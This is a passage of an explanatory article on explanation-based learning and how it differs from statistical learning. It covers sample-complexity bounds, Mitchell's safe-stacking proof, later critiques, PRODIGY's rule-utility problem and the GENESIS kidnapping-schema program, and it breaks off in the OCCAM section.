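# Explanation-based learning: acquiring causal rules from a few examples, compared with statistical learning

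## What explanation-based learning is and how statistical learning differs

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a way of learning a general rule from one or a few examples. The learner uses what it already knows to explain why an example turned out as it did, and then generalizes the explanation. Computer scientists developed EBL as a machine-learning method in the early 1980s, and psychologists later adopted it as an account of how infants learn the rules that physical objects follow. It is usually contrasted with statistical learning, in which the learner finds regularities across examples without first explaining why they hold. Today's AI systems learn mostly statistically, from enormous numbers of examples, and critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that they also need explicit rules and causal knowledge.

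Suppose a child watches someone set a box down at the edge of a shelf. The box is red cardboard with a star on the lid, and it is bulky at one end and narrow at the other. The bulky end sticks out past the edge, and when the person lets go, the box falls. A minute earlier, a similar box stayed in place when its bulky end was on the shelf. Which of these features should the child remember?

A statistical learner would record each box's features and whether it fell. After a single fall, redness, the star and the position of the bulky end all predict falling equally well. Then a blue box falls, which counts against redness, and a box with a star stays up, which counts against the star. After enough boxes, only the position of the bulky end still predicts the outcome. The learner now has a good rule for predicting falls, and it didn't need an explanation of why the bulky end matters to find it.

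Infants use statistical learning. Wang (2019), in *Regularity detection and explanation-based learning jointly support learning about physical events*, describes an experiment in which Kirkham and colleagues showed babies of two, five and eight months a series of shapes in a patterned order. The babies looked longer at a series that broke the pattern than at one that kept it, which suggests that they had learned the pattern. Nothing about the shapes explained their order. The strength of statistical learning is that it works even when there is nothing to explain or the learner knows too little to explain anything.

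An explanation-based learner starts from its domain theory, meaning the facts and rules it already has about the subject. The child's might contain these:

- A thing falls unless something holds it up.
- A shelf holds up only what is over it.
- The bigger part of a thing is the heavier part.
- If the heavier part of a stiff object has nothing under it, that part goes down and takes the rest along.

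The child can use these to build an explanation, a chain of steps from the domain theory to the outcome. The bulky end is bigger, so it is heavier. It is past the edge, so nothing is under it. It therefore goes down and takes the narrow end with it. The color and the star are not in the chain, so the learner can drop them after one example, without having to see a blue box. In the early programs, this chain was a logical proof. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, define an explanation as a proof that the example satisfies the definition of the concept, and illustrate it with stacking one object safely on another.

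The learner then generalizes. The chain doesn't depend on the object being a cardboard box or on the support being this particular shelf, so the learner can replace both with variables: if the bigger part of any stiff object x lies beyond the edge of any support y, x falls. This is a candidate rule, meaning a general rule drawn from an explanation but not yet confirmed by further cases. It covers crates on tables and books on windowsills, which the child has not seen fall.

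The candidate rule may also be false, because the third item in the child's domain theory is only roughly true. For example, the child could construct the same explanation for a box with a lump of lead in its narrow end, but the prediction would be wrong. So the learner should test the rule on further exemplars (single observed cases) before adopting it. This step, called confirmation, follows explanation and generalization.

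In Wang's version of explanation-based learning, an infant begins to look for an explanation only after noticing that two similar events came out differently, as when one box falls and a nearly identical one stays put. The infant then looks for a feature that differs between the two events and could have caused the different outcomes, explains how, and verifies the resulting rule on one or more new cases. In experiments with lopsided objects, infants needed only two or three such pairs of events to learn the rule.

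The original method, described by Mitchell and colleagues, has two steps, explain and generalize. It needs no confirmation step as long as the domain theory is true, because whatever follows by proof from true premises is true. The entry *Explanation-Based Learning* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, by Gerald DeJong and Shiau Hong Lim, distinguishes the original and modern versions by what they require of the domain theory. Originally, the theory had to guarantee whatever the learner inferred from it. In modern EBL, it can be approximate and incomplete, and the learner treats an inference from it as one kind of evidence ("analytic" evidence) to weigh together with the data.

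DeJong, a computer scientist who helped found the field, argued that the relaxed version is the one that matters outside toy problems. The 2009 talk *Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Science, and Explanation-Based Learning* uses the example of the rule that birds fly. Penguins and birds with broken wings are exceptions, and the list of qualifications has no end. Almost any general statement about the real world has this problem, including the four about boxes. A learner with an imperfect theory has to look at more boxes.

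A causal rule describes what would happen if someone changed something, as well as what tends to occur together. If every box the child has seen with its bulky end over the edge was red, and every other box was blue, then "red boxes fall" fits everything the child has seen. But that rule would fail if someone repainted a box. The rule about the bulky end would still hold, and the child could also use it to work out that turning the box around would keep it from falling.

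An explanation-based learner can derive a causal rule, a definite claim about what would happen if a feature were changed, from a single observation in which nobody changed anything. If its domain theory is false, the rule will be false too. A statistical learner can also find a causal rule if its data include cases where someone deliberately varied one feature and left the others alone.

### Why the number of examples matters

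A rule can fit the examples by luck. Robert Schapire, a computer scientist, demonstrated this to a class at Princeton (Schapire and Cofer 2018, *COS 511*). He asked the students to label each whole number from 1 to 30 with a 0 or a 1, then compared their lists with "correct" labels that had come from coin flips. The best student on the numbers 1 to 10 got only 20% of them wrong, but the same student got 40% wrong on 11 to 20. Because the labels were random, there was no rule to find, and every student's expected error on new numbers was 50%. With a roomful of students guessing, one of them was likely to do well on ten numbers by chance. In a larger class, the best guess would probably have fit those ten labels even better, but its expected error on new numbers would still have been 50%.

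Learning theorists have a standard bound that says how many examples protect a learner against this kind of luck. Let H be the set of rules the learner is willing to consider, and |H| the number of rules in it. Let ε be the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ the chance it will accept of ending up with a rule worse than that. Suppose the learner picks a rule that fits all of its m examples. The proof, which the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* of Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents gives in full, is short:

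1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random case right with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. It gets m independent random cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all m cases is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm).
4. Require this to be at most δ and solve for m.

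The result is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the child can note 20 yes/no features of each box (red or not, starred or not, bulky end out or not) and considers only conjunctions, rules like "a box falls if its bulky end is out and it is not glued down". Such a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3^20 rules, or about 3.5 billion. (This leaves out the rule that no box ever falls, which would not change the result.) With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the child wants to be 95% sure of a rule that is right at least nine times in ten. Since ln(3^20) is about 21.97 and ln(20) is about 3.00, the bound is (21.97 + 3.00) / 0.1, or about 250 examples.

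If the child somehow knew that only three of the 20 features could matter, there would be 27 rules left. The same calculation for other sets of rules gives this:

| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions over 20 features | about 3.5 billion | about 250 |
| Conjunctions over 3 features | 27 | about 63 |
| A single rule, fixed in advance | 1 | about 30 |

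The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of |H|, the number of rules. Ten extra features would multiply the rules by 59,049 but add only about 110 examples. The logarithm also limits the savings from removing rules, which matters more for EBL. Cutting 3.5 billion rules to one saves many examples but still leaves far more than three.

The last row is the one to compare with explanation-based learning, because the learner has already explained one box and only has to check a single candidate rule. It still needs about 30 random cases before the cases by themselves justify the rule to this standard. A rule that is wrong one time in ten will pass three random checks 73% of the time, and even a rule that is wrong half the time will pass them one time in eight. After three successes, the learner can be 95% confident only that the rule's error rate is below about 63%.

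So a learner that is right to adopt a rule after two or three confirming cases must get most of its justification from something other than those cases. In EBL it comes from the domain theory. The child had good reason to believe the rule about the bulky end before seeing the second box, because the rule followed from what the child already believed about weight and support. The formula doesn't include this background knowledge. It treats all the rules in H alike, so "red boxes fall" and "boxes fall when the bulky end is out" start out equal. To favor the second rule, the learner needs a prior, the probability it assigns to each rule before the new examples come in. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the confirming cases.

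The bound assumes random examples, but a parent or an experimenter often picks a child's examples to be instructive. A child learns far more from two boxes that differ in one feature and have different outcomes than from two boxes chosen at random. A well-taught learner may therefore need fewer than 30 or 250 examples. But even good teaching is limited, because each box gives only one yes/no outcome. Three boxes can sort the rules into at most eight groups, so with 27 possible rules, at least one group will contain four or more rules that the boxes can't distinguish. With 3.5 billion possible rules, it takes at least 32 perfectly chosen boxes to single out one rule in every case.

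The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the child has learned from cardboard boxes at home, the bound covers more cardboard boxes at home but not marble statues, however many boxes the child has seen. Being right about cases unlike any in the training examples is called out-of-range generalization. An explanation can help with this, since the steps about weight and support apply to marble as well as to cardboard. But the learner has only the domain theory for judging whether those steps apply to a given new case, and the theory may be wrong.

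### Every learner starts with assumptions

A statistical learner also has to assume something in advance. The 250 examples in the table depend on the assumption that the rule is a conjunction. If the child instead considers every possible way of sorting boxes by 20 yes/no features into fallers and stayers, the bound rises to about 7.3 million examples, which is more than the 1,048,576 different boxes those features can describe. Without any assumption about the rule, the learner has no basis for predicting whether a box it hasn't seen will fall, because for every rule under which the box falls, there is another, equally consistent with the record, under which it stays.

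Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that take a learner beyond its data. DeJong calls it unavoidable and says that learning from a blank slate is mathematically inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it usually enters through the choice of features, because the designer of a statistical program gives it only the features he or she presumes to be relevant. For example, someone chose to include the position of the bulky end in the list of 20 features and to leave out the day of the week.

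Different learners have different biases, and DeJong has a nice demonstration of how far apart they can be. Take pictures of handwritten digits. A support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier of the time, got its error down to 1.2% with 60,000 training examples. People make almost no errors, and DeJong's guess was that they need fewer than 100 examples. Now scramble the pixels, using the same scrambling for every picture. People go to 50% error. The machine stays at 1.2%, because to the machine it is the same problem. It had never used the fact that neighboring pixels belong together, and people had been relying on little else. (Other statistical learners do use it. A convolutional network has an assumption about neighboring pixels built into its wiring, and scrambling takes that advantage away.)

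The bias can also come from experience. Wang cites a study by Lew-Williams and Saffran in which ten-month-olds had to pick words out of a stream of speech sounds. The babies found three-syllable words more easily if they had previously heard other three-syllable words than if they had heard two-syllable ones. Prior knowledge therefore affects even this clear case of statistical learning.

The two kinds of learning therefore differ in degree and in where their knowledge comes from. In a typical statistical learner, the prior knowledge is general and stays the same for every example. It covers which features to record, what form a rule may take, and which inputs count as close together. In an explanation-based learner, it consists of particular claims about the subject, which the learner combines afresh to explain each example. One such claim can greatly reduce the number of labeled examples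 needed. DeJong asks how to tell a ketch from a schooner. Both are sailing boats with two masts, they look much alike, and individual boats vary a lot, so the task is hard for a learner that works from image statistics. The learner then gets a hint that the difference depends on which mast is higher, the fore or the aft. The hint adds no pictures, but it leaves only two possible rules, and these disagree about every boat, so one labeled picture is enough to choose between them.

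Russell Greiner writes in MITECS, an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences, that most learners need a great many examples before they can offer any guarantee, while many explanation-based learners try to learn from a single solved problem. He adds that the problem solver "must know a great deal initially". His example is a program that looks for someone to borrow money from. It already has rules saying that rich relatives may lend, that uncles are relatives and that people who own houses are rich. After working out that one particular uncle would lend, it stores a new rule that any uncle who owns a house is a lender. The program can now find such uncles faster, but the new rule follows entirely from the old ones.

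Comparing one example with thousands is less straightforward than it sounds, because the explanation-based learner's count leaves out whatever it took to get the domain theory. In the early programs, a person typed it in. On Wang's account, infants draw on basic principles about objects, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight and that two solid objects cannot pass through each other. A learner that had to acquire its domain theory from data would have needed examples for that too, perhaps very many. The saving is still real if the same few principles can explain many rules, for boxes, ramps, lids and towers, because the learner has to get them only once. There would be little saving if each new rule needed its own hand-made theory.

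## Safe stacking: a rule from one example and its proof

By 1985 several research groups had written programs that could learn a rule from a single explained example, but each program turned the explanation into a rule in its own way. Mitchell and colleagues proposed one procedure to replace these methods and called it explanation-based generalization (EBG). EBG takes knowledge about a subject as input, so the same procedure can learn rules about furniture, cups or calculus.

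Their main example is about stacking. From one description of a box on an end table, a program should learn when it is safe to put one object on top of another. It has four inputs:

- The goal concept defines what the program should learn to recognize. Here, x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- The training example is one case that fits the concept. Object 1 is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. It is on object 2, a blue end table. The description also lists who owns each object.
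- In the domain theory, an object's weight is its volume times its density, and an object that weighs less than another is lighter than it. By default, an end table weighs 5. And 0.1 is less than 5.
- The operationality criterion lists the terms that the learned rule may use. Here these are the terms that describe the example, such as color, volume and density, plus a few easy tests, such as whether one number is less than another.

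The program already has a correct definition of safe stacking, but it can't apply the definition directly because the description of a new box won't include whether the box is lighter than a given table. The operationality criterion makes this a learning problem because it requires a rule that the program can check against the features in the description.

### The proof and the backward pass

EBG first explains the example by proving, from the domain theory, that it fits the goal concept. Here is the proof for the box, with the reasons for each line indented below it:

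```
The box is safe to stack on the table
   The box is lighter than the table
      The box weighs 0.1
         Its volume is 1
         Its density is 0.1
      The table weighs 5
         It is an end table
      0.1 is less than 5
```

The proof uses only three facts about the two objects: the box's volume, the box's density, and that object 2 is an end table. The program drops the colors and the owners because the proof doesn't use them. For the same reason, it drops two facts that a person might have kept, that object 1 is a box and that it was on the table. The program has derived from its theory that the stack is safe, without using the observation that the stack stayed up.

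These three facts are still about one box. Its volume matters, but the program has yet to find out which other volumes would do. So in the second step, generalization, it runs the proof backward from the conclusion, with variables in place of the two objects. At each line it works out what must be true for the same part of the domain theory to apply:

1. Start with "x is safe to stack on y". The proof reached this conclusion because the box was lighter, so it is enough that x is lighter than y.
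2. For that, it is enough that x weighs some amount w1, y weighs some amount w2, and w1 is less than w2.
3. The proof got the box's weight from its volume and density. So replace "x weighs w1" with "x has volume v and density d", and write v × d for w1.
4. The proof got the table's weight from the default. So replace "y weighs w2" with "y is an end table", and write 5 for w2.
5. Nothing in the theory derives one number being less than another from something simpler, so the comparison stays. It is now v × d < 5.

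The finished rule is that x is safe to stack on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. A crate with volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, which is under the limit, although the crate is twenty times the size of the original box. A block with volume 2 and density 3 weighs 6, which is over the limit.

The number 5 stays a constant because the theory gives that weight only for end tables. Some earlier programs skipped the backward pass and replaced every constant with a variable, which can make the result too general or too specific. *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer* (Mooney and Bennett, 1986) illustrates both errors with plans from STRIPS, a robot planner of the early 1970s. In one plan, the robot walks into room 2 and then makes a special push that works only from room 2. Replacing every constant with a variable makes this plan too general,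 because it would let the robot walk into any room before the push. In the other plan, the robot walks from room 1 to room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. The same replacement makes this plan too specific, because the box must always end up in the room where the robot started, although nothing in the plan depends on that.

A statistical learner could also discover the stacking rule, but only if its candidate features included the product of volume and density. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the statistical programs of the time tried simple features before complex ones, so they would have had to work through a vast number of irrelevant features before reaching this one. A program that tests combinations of features also has to test irrelevant ones, such as whether the two objects' owners are of different sexes. EBG doesn't search through such combinations, because it gets the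 product directly from the proof.

Because the rule follows from the theory, the program doesn't strictly need an example. Mitchell and colleagues mention a program by Jack Mostow that turned general advice about the card game Hearts into usable instructions without seeing a game. They show why an example is still useful with a second problem, adapted from a program by Winston and colleagues, in which a cup is anything liftable, stable and open at the top. According to the domain theory, a light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with a hollow that points upward is an open vessel. From one cup, EBG derives a rule in terms of parts that a camera could pick out: a light object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward hollow is a cup. The example directs the program to a design that exists. Without it, a program with a fuller theory would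 have to derive every possible design for a cup, including many that nobody has made.

A rule learned this way covers only cases with the same proof as its example. The cup rule doesn't cover a styrofoam cup without a handle. The stacking rule doesn't apply to a heavy box on a steel bench, although the goal concept counts anything that isn't fragile as a safe support. Each rule gives a sufficient condition, and the program needs more examples to cover the other ways of meeting the definition.

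### Rules that are too narrow and rules that are too broad

DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in the journal's next issue with *Explanation-Based Learning: An Alternative View*. They thought EBG's rules often kept unimportant details of the example. Suppose the domain theory gives ashtrays a default weight of 1. The theory then implies that an ashtray of unknown density is lighter than an end table, but the learned rule can't reach that conclusion because it requires a volume and a density. The rule has this requirement only because the program happened to compute the first box's weight from those two numbers. Similarly, EBG would have learned from a kidnapping story that the kidnapper has to use a telephone.

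Their remedy is to cut off the lower branches of the proof when the program can easily redo them for a new case. For stacking, this could give the rule that anything weighing less than 5 is safe on an end table, and the program could find the weight by any available method.

To decide which parts are easy, Mitchell and colleagues had someone supply a list of acceptable terms, but DeJong and Mooney objected that nobody had explained how to draw up the list. They also doubted that a list of terms could work, because the same term can be easy to check in one case and practically impossible in another. It is easy to determine whether "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, but in 1986 nobody could say whether Fermat's last theorem was. Likewise, the volume of a box is easy to calculate, but the volume of an irregular lump isn't. DeJong and Mooney proposed that the program count a goal as easy if it already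 has a stored method for achieving it, so the list would grow as the program learned.

EBG also doesn't specify where the explanation comes from. A program could find the proof unaided, but it is far easier to watch someone else solve the problem and work out why the solution succeeded. DeJong and Mooney imagine a program that has the laws of physics and the goal of turning electricity into light. On its own, it would face a search like Edison's, and it might find the neon light instead of the ordinary light bulb. The hint "try tungsten" would make the ordinary bulb much easier to find.

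However, a learner that watches others can pick up their bad habits. In another of DeJong and Mooney's examples, someone shows a robot arm how to assemble a miniature bench with three slow straight-line movements and a rotation. All four contribute to the result, so the explanation includes them and EBG keeps them. But one faster movement could replace the first two straight-line movements and the rotation, and the robot could work this out from the domain theory it already has. DeJong and Mooney therefore added a step in which the program looks for more efficient ways to reach each intermediate goal.

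They also found a technical gap in EBG. Its backward pass generalizes the conditions of a rule but leaves the conclusion unchanged, and sometimes the conclusion needs to be narrower. In their example, a proof about a killing, the killer and the victim are the same person. EBG collects conditions about this one person but draws a conclusion about any x killing any y. Running the proof forward again from the general conditions fixes this by establishing that x and y must be the same. Mooney and Bennett's own algorithm needs only one pass because it keeps a single list of all the substitutions and applies it to the whole proof at the end.

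Their reply describes a rule that is too broad. The program by Winston and colleagues had no general rule about handles, so it inferred that a cup was liftable by analogy with a suitcase, which is liftable because of its handle. By that reasoning, a small pail with a suitcase handle across the top would count as a cup. But nobody could drink from it comfortably while holding the handle, because the hand would be in the way.

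Adding "one can drink from it" to the definition of a cup doesn't solve the problem, because the requirements can interfere. The pail's handle makes it liftable, and its shape would make it fine to drink from if the handle were not where it is. A program could check every pair of requirements for interference, but DeJong and Mooney estimate that this would take "eons" for an object as complex as a drinking cup. They suggest that the program ignore such interactions until one causes a failure, and then go back to the old proof. Here, drinking failed because a hand was in the way, and the hand was there because of where the handle was. The proof used the handle to show that the object was liftable, so the program should repair that step.

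This use of the proof seems at least as valuable as the original generalization. When a counterexample shows that a rule is wrong, a learner with a proof can trace the failure to one step, while a statistical learner can't tell from that one example which of the pail's features is responsible. DeJong and Mooney wanted the field to use the broader name "explanation-based learning" partly because explanations could narrow rules as well as widen them. This was a plan, though, and they knew of no existing program that clearly narrowed rules this way.

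### Does the program learn anything?

The domain theory and the goal concept already implied everything in the stacking rule. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) turned this observation into a precise objection. It uses Allen Newell's way of describing computer systems, in which an ideal agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Dietterich counts a system as having gained knowledge only if some statement now follows from what it knows that didn't follow before.

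By this standard, LEX2 learns nothing. LEX2 was a program by Mitchell's group that solved integrals and used explanations to learn which technique to try first. Given enough time and memory, it could already solve every solvable integral in its domain by trying all the techniques in every order. After learning, it solved the same integrals faster. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, meaning that performance improves while knowledge stays the same.

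A related result strengthens the objection. Programmers have long used partial evaluation, which rewrites a program into an equivalent but faster one by working out some of its steps in advance. In 1988, van Harmelen and Bundy showed that explanation-based generalization and partial evaluation are equivalent in logic programming, as Taupe, Weinzierl and Friedrich (2020) recount in *Conflict Generalisation in ASP*. They add that nothing factually new is learned from the example.

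Mitchell and colleagues had accepted the point but called it somewhat misleading, using chess as their example. Anyone who has heard the rules of chess knows in principle the best move in every position, because it follows from the rules. Dietterich agrees that this is awkward, and finds it "very unsatisfying" that, on the strict definition, a grand master who has studied for years knows no more chess than a beginner who has just heard the rules. The paper partly answers the problem by dividing the player in two. One part has the rules and could search every line of play if it had unlimited time. The other stores patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and its knowledge does grow.

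Speed can also determine whether a program solves a problem at all. In *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, Tadepalli and Natarajan (1996) count a program as having learned only if its worst-case running time ends up growing more slowly with problem size than that of brute-force search. They concentrate on programs that go from exponential to polynomial time. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps before learning and n^3 afterward, a problem of size 50 goes from about a million billion steps to 125,000. They prove that a learner can achieve this kind of improvement from a reasonable number of solved problems if the set of methods it considers is not too large and contains an efficient one that matches its teacher's solutions. Without the solved problems, finding the efficient method can be computationally infeasible, even for a learner with a complete description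 of the domain.

In a practical example from Taupe and colleagues, a program assigns people's belongings to cabinets and cabinets to rooms. Each room may contain only one person's things, so no cabinet can contain two people's things. An earlier researcher had added this logically redundant constraint by hand to help the solver avoid dead ends. Taupe and colleagues' program derived almost the same constraint automatically by generalizing from the conflicts it ran into. Learned constraints let solvers handle up to 64% more of the test problems.

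EBG's rule is fully justified, but the objection is correct that EBG can't discover anything beyond its theory. It can't find out that end tables weigh 8 if the theory gives 5. Statistical programs can make discoveries, but Dietterich finds a different fault with them. If AQ11, a successful program that learned from examples, is told that a small red square and a big black circle are pretty and a small black circle isn't, it might conclude that everything big or red is pretty. "Everything big or square is pretty" is equally short and fits the examples equally well, and AQ11 has no reason based on the subject matter to choose one rule over the other.

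A system can combine explanation-based learning with induction. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) got Soar, a general problem-solving system that uses explanation-based learning, to memorize new facts and to generalize from several examples. By Dietterich's definition, that is new knowledge. A proof alone can't supply it, so it had to come from the examples and an inductive leap.

### When the domain theory is bad

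Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume that, for most real learning tasks, a learner starts with a theory strong enough to prove things. They described three ways a theory can fall short.

The domain theory can be incomplete. For example, no theory of economics can prove that a particular share had to double in price within a year. An incomplete theory can still support a plausible explanation, which can help the learner choose which features to look at first. In this case, the company's cash reserves may matter, but the middle initial of its president probably doesn't.

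A theory can also be complete but too slow to use. In principle, quantum physics could explain why the box is safe on the table, and the rules of chess could explain why an opening move is good, but nobody could carry out either proof. People instead use approximations, such as the idea that a king is safe behind plenty of its own pieces. These make explanation feasible, but they are sometimes false, so the learner also has to judge when to trust them.

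Finally, the stacking theory contradicts itself. Suppose an end table has a volume of 10 and a density of 0.3. It weighs 3 by the multiplication rule and 5 by the default, so a box that weighs 4 is both heavier and lighter than the table. The program can prove that the box is lighter. The learned rule would also classify this stack as safe, because it doesn't use the table's actual weight.

Mitchell and colleagues expected the solution to involve more examples, and they discussed several ways of combining examples with explanations. Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM first searched the voting records of members of Congress for regularities, such as midwesterners voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain them. The explanations helped to rule out coincidences. Another approach is to explain each example first and then look for what the resulting generalizations have in common. This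 needs fewer examples than a purely statistical method, but it still involves inferences that the learner can't justify. Smadar Kedar-Cabelli proposed merging the explanations themselves. If one cup is graspable because it has a handle and another because it is conical, the merged rule allows either. None of these methods was well developed in 1986, and confirming a rule on further cases before adopting it came later.

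Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, went further and blamed the decision to treat explanations as proofs. In Zito-Wolf's view, this decision made the method easier to implement but excluded much of what people learn from experience, including rough expectations about an action's results.

### When learned rules slow a program down

Even a true and useful rule takes time to use, because the program has to check whether it applies. Mitchell and colleagues noted in passing that a rule whose conditions take a lot of computation to check could slow a problem solver down. Steven Minton showed how serious this could be with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for choosing its next step. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) stated that the total benefit of using a rule has to outweigh the total effort of testing whether it applies.

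Zito-Wolf's review is of Minton's 1988 book on PRODIGY, which replaced the list of acceptable terms with a measurement. The utility of a rule is the average search effort it saves minus the average cost of using it. The program pays for the check every time but saves effort only when the rule applies, so the formula is

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking

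Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, which happens at one decision in 20, and checking its conditions takes 4 milliseconds at every decision. Its utility is 50 × 0.05 − 4, or −1.5 milliseconds per decision. The rule is correct, but the program would run faster without it. If the program could simplify the conditions so that a check took 1 millisecond, the rule would save 1.5 milliseconds per decision.

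PRODIGY rewrote its rules in simpler forms, because explanations tend to produce complicated expressions (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1986, *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*). It then monitored each rule in use and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved. Only about 20% of the rules were kept.

Minton tested the program on several hundred problems in three small domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY was two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, and about as fast as with rules written by hand. Both the simplification and the discarding were critical to this result. In two of the three domains, PRODIGY also beat a rival method that stored whole sequences of successful steps.

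Most of the useful rules came from explaining why a choice had failed or why two goals had interfered with each other, and few from explaining successes. Zito-Wolf cites an analysis by Oren Etzioni that may account for this. Explanations of success tend to be recursive, meaning that a step contains another step of the same kind, which makes it hard to get an efficient rule from them. Explanations of failure usually don't have this structure. If Etzioni is right, the advantage of learning from failures is partly due to these three domains.

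The speedup is real but modest. A rule that eliminates bad choices at every step should save proportionally more on larger problems, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Zito-Wolf didn't find this pattern clearly in Minton's data. Minton also helped PRODIGY by ordering its training problems from easy to hard, because it learned better rules from simple ones. A learner outside the laboratory can't count on getting problems in that order.

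Measuring rules one at a time can also overstate their value. If two rules eliminate the same bad choice, each looks valuable alone, but the second saves nothing once the program has the first. *COMPOSER* therefore defines a rule's utility relative to the planner that will use it, including the planner's existing rules, and describes a system that adopts a rule only when the evidence makes an improvement highly probable. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom changed how Soar builds a rule from an explanation, so that using the rule provably takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces. Choosing what to keep remains difficult for any program that stores its own solutions, as some language-model agents now do with libraries of skills. Taupe and colleagues' solver could derive an overwhelming number of correct constraints, so it generalized only from the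 conflicts that occurred most often.

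## Kidnapping stories: learning a causal rule with an incomplete theory

The stacking program started with all the knowledge it needed to prove that a stack was safe. Nobody has a theory that complete about people, yet a reader can learn how an unfamiliar kind of crime works from one story. *Generalizations Based on Explanations* (DeJong, 1981) described a system that could learn from one example, and *Learning Schemata for Natural Language Processing* (Mooney and DeJong, 1985) presented a program that did so with short English stories. When a character achieved an important goal in a way that was new to the program, the program worked out why the plan had succeeded and stored a general version of it, called a schema.

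The program was called GENESIS, and one of its stories was about a kidnapping. John points a gun at Mary, drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. He telephones her father, Fred, who is a millionaire, and offers to release her for $250,000. Fred pays and John lets Mary go. The story also mentions that Mary is wearing blue jeans.

GENESIS had no schema for kidnapping. It did have schemas for threatening, driving, telephoning, capturing someone and making a bargain. Each of these listed the smaller actions that make it up, what has to be true beforehand, what the action changes, and why a person would do it. GENESIS also had inference rules, such as that a father is a parent. From these it built a network of links that ended with John having the money, which DeJong and Mooney print in full. The main links are these:

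1. John's gun and his order to get into the car are a threat. The threat gets Mary into the car, and the drive and the locked door complete a capture. As a result, John holds Mary captive.
2. Because of the telephone call, Fred believes that John holds her captive.
3. Fred is Mary's father, so he is her parent, so he has a close relationship with her, so he wants her free more than he wants to keep $250,000.
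4. Fred has millions, so he has $250,000.
5. John wants the money more than he wants to keep Mary. Both men therefore have a reason to bargain, and the bargain gives John the money.

The story leaves out most of the characters' motives, such as Fred's affection for Mary. GENESIS had to infer this affection from its domain theory. Without a rule that parents care about their children, it could not have explained the payment.

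GENESIS then removed whatever the explanation could do without:

| Detail in the story | What the schema keeps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mary's blue jeans | Nothing | They played no part in getting the money |
| The gun, the car and the hotel | The kidnapper captures someone | Any other way of capturing her would have done |
| The telephone | The kidnapper contacts the payer | Only the payer's resulting belief matters |
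| Fred is Mary's father | The payer has a close relationship with the hostage | The relationship is enough to motivate the payment |

Finally, it replaced John, Fred, Mary and the $250,000 with variables. In the resulting schema, one person captures another, tells a third person who cares about the captive and has money, and trades the captive for the money.

Mooney (1987), in *Integrated Learning of Words and their Underlying Concepts*, tested whether the schema helped GENESIS explain new stories. In one short story, Ted is Alice's husband, a kidnapper takes Alice into a room, and Bob gets $75,000 and releases her. The story leaves out the ransom demand and doesn't identify who paid. GENESIS could explain this story and two similar ones only after learning the schema. The test doesn't isolate the schema's effect, though, because each story also contained a word that GENESIS had learned from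 the first kidnapping story: "kidnap", "kidnapper" or "ransom". GENESIS inferred the meanings of such words from their place in the plan, and the inference could be wrong. If the first story had Fred paying "the moolah", GENESIS inferred that moolah was a kidnapper's payment, and it dropped the link to kidnapping only after processing a story about a murder for an inheritance that also used the word.

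People can learn a plan from one story too. In *Schema Acquisition from One Example*, Ahn, Mooney and colleagues (1987) gave students a story about four friends who each want something that costs $240 but can save only $60 every three months. The friends pool their savings, and each takes the whole pot once, in an order drawn from a hat, a scheme known in Korea as a kyeah. Eleven students described the general method behind this story and two others. They included 84% of the conditions the plans needed, such as equal contributions, and left out or generalized 88% of the incidental details, such as the shops. In another experiment, students who had read only the stories correctly answered 83% of yes/no questions about the plans, compared with 81% for students who had read abstract descriptions of the plans. A day after reading a story, 17 students got 84% of general questions right but only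 60% of questions about its specific facts, which suggests that they had generalized while reading.

The groups were small, and the researchers decided by hand which details an explanation-based learner should keep, because the stories were too complex for GENESIS. A 1992 follow-up by Ahn, Brewer and Mooney (listed in the University of Texas at Austin Machine Learning Research Group's *Publications*) found that people learned this way to a significant degree only when they actively used the background information they had been given. Ahn and colleagues also point out that nobody could work out a wedding ceremony from one example, because much of it is convention with no causal reason behind it.

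GENESIS depended on schemas that people had written for it. *Mining Logical Event Schemas From Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lawley and Schubert, 2022) describes a system that gets its example situations from a language model, but it also starts from simple schemas for behavior.

### What OCCAM does when it has no explanation

GENESIS learned only from plans it could explain. OCCAM, a program by the computer scientist Michael Pazzani, could also learn when its theory had gaps. In *Explanation and Generalization Based Memory*, Pazzani (1985) gave it four kidnapping stories, one after another. Its starting theory covered coercion in general, for example that people want to protect family members from threats, but had no rules about kidnapping.

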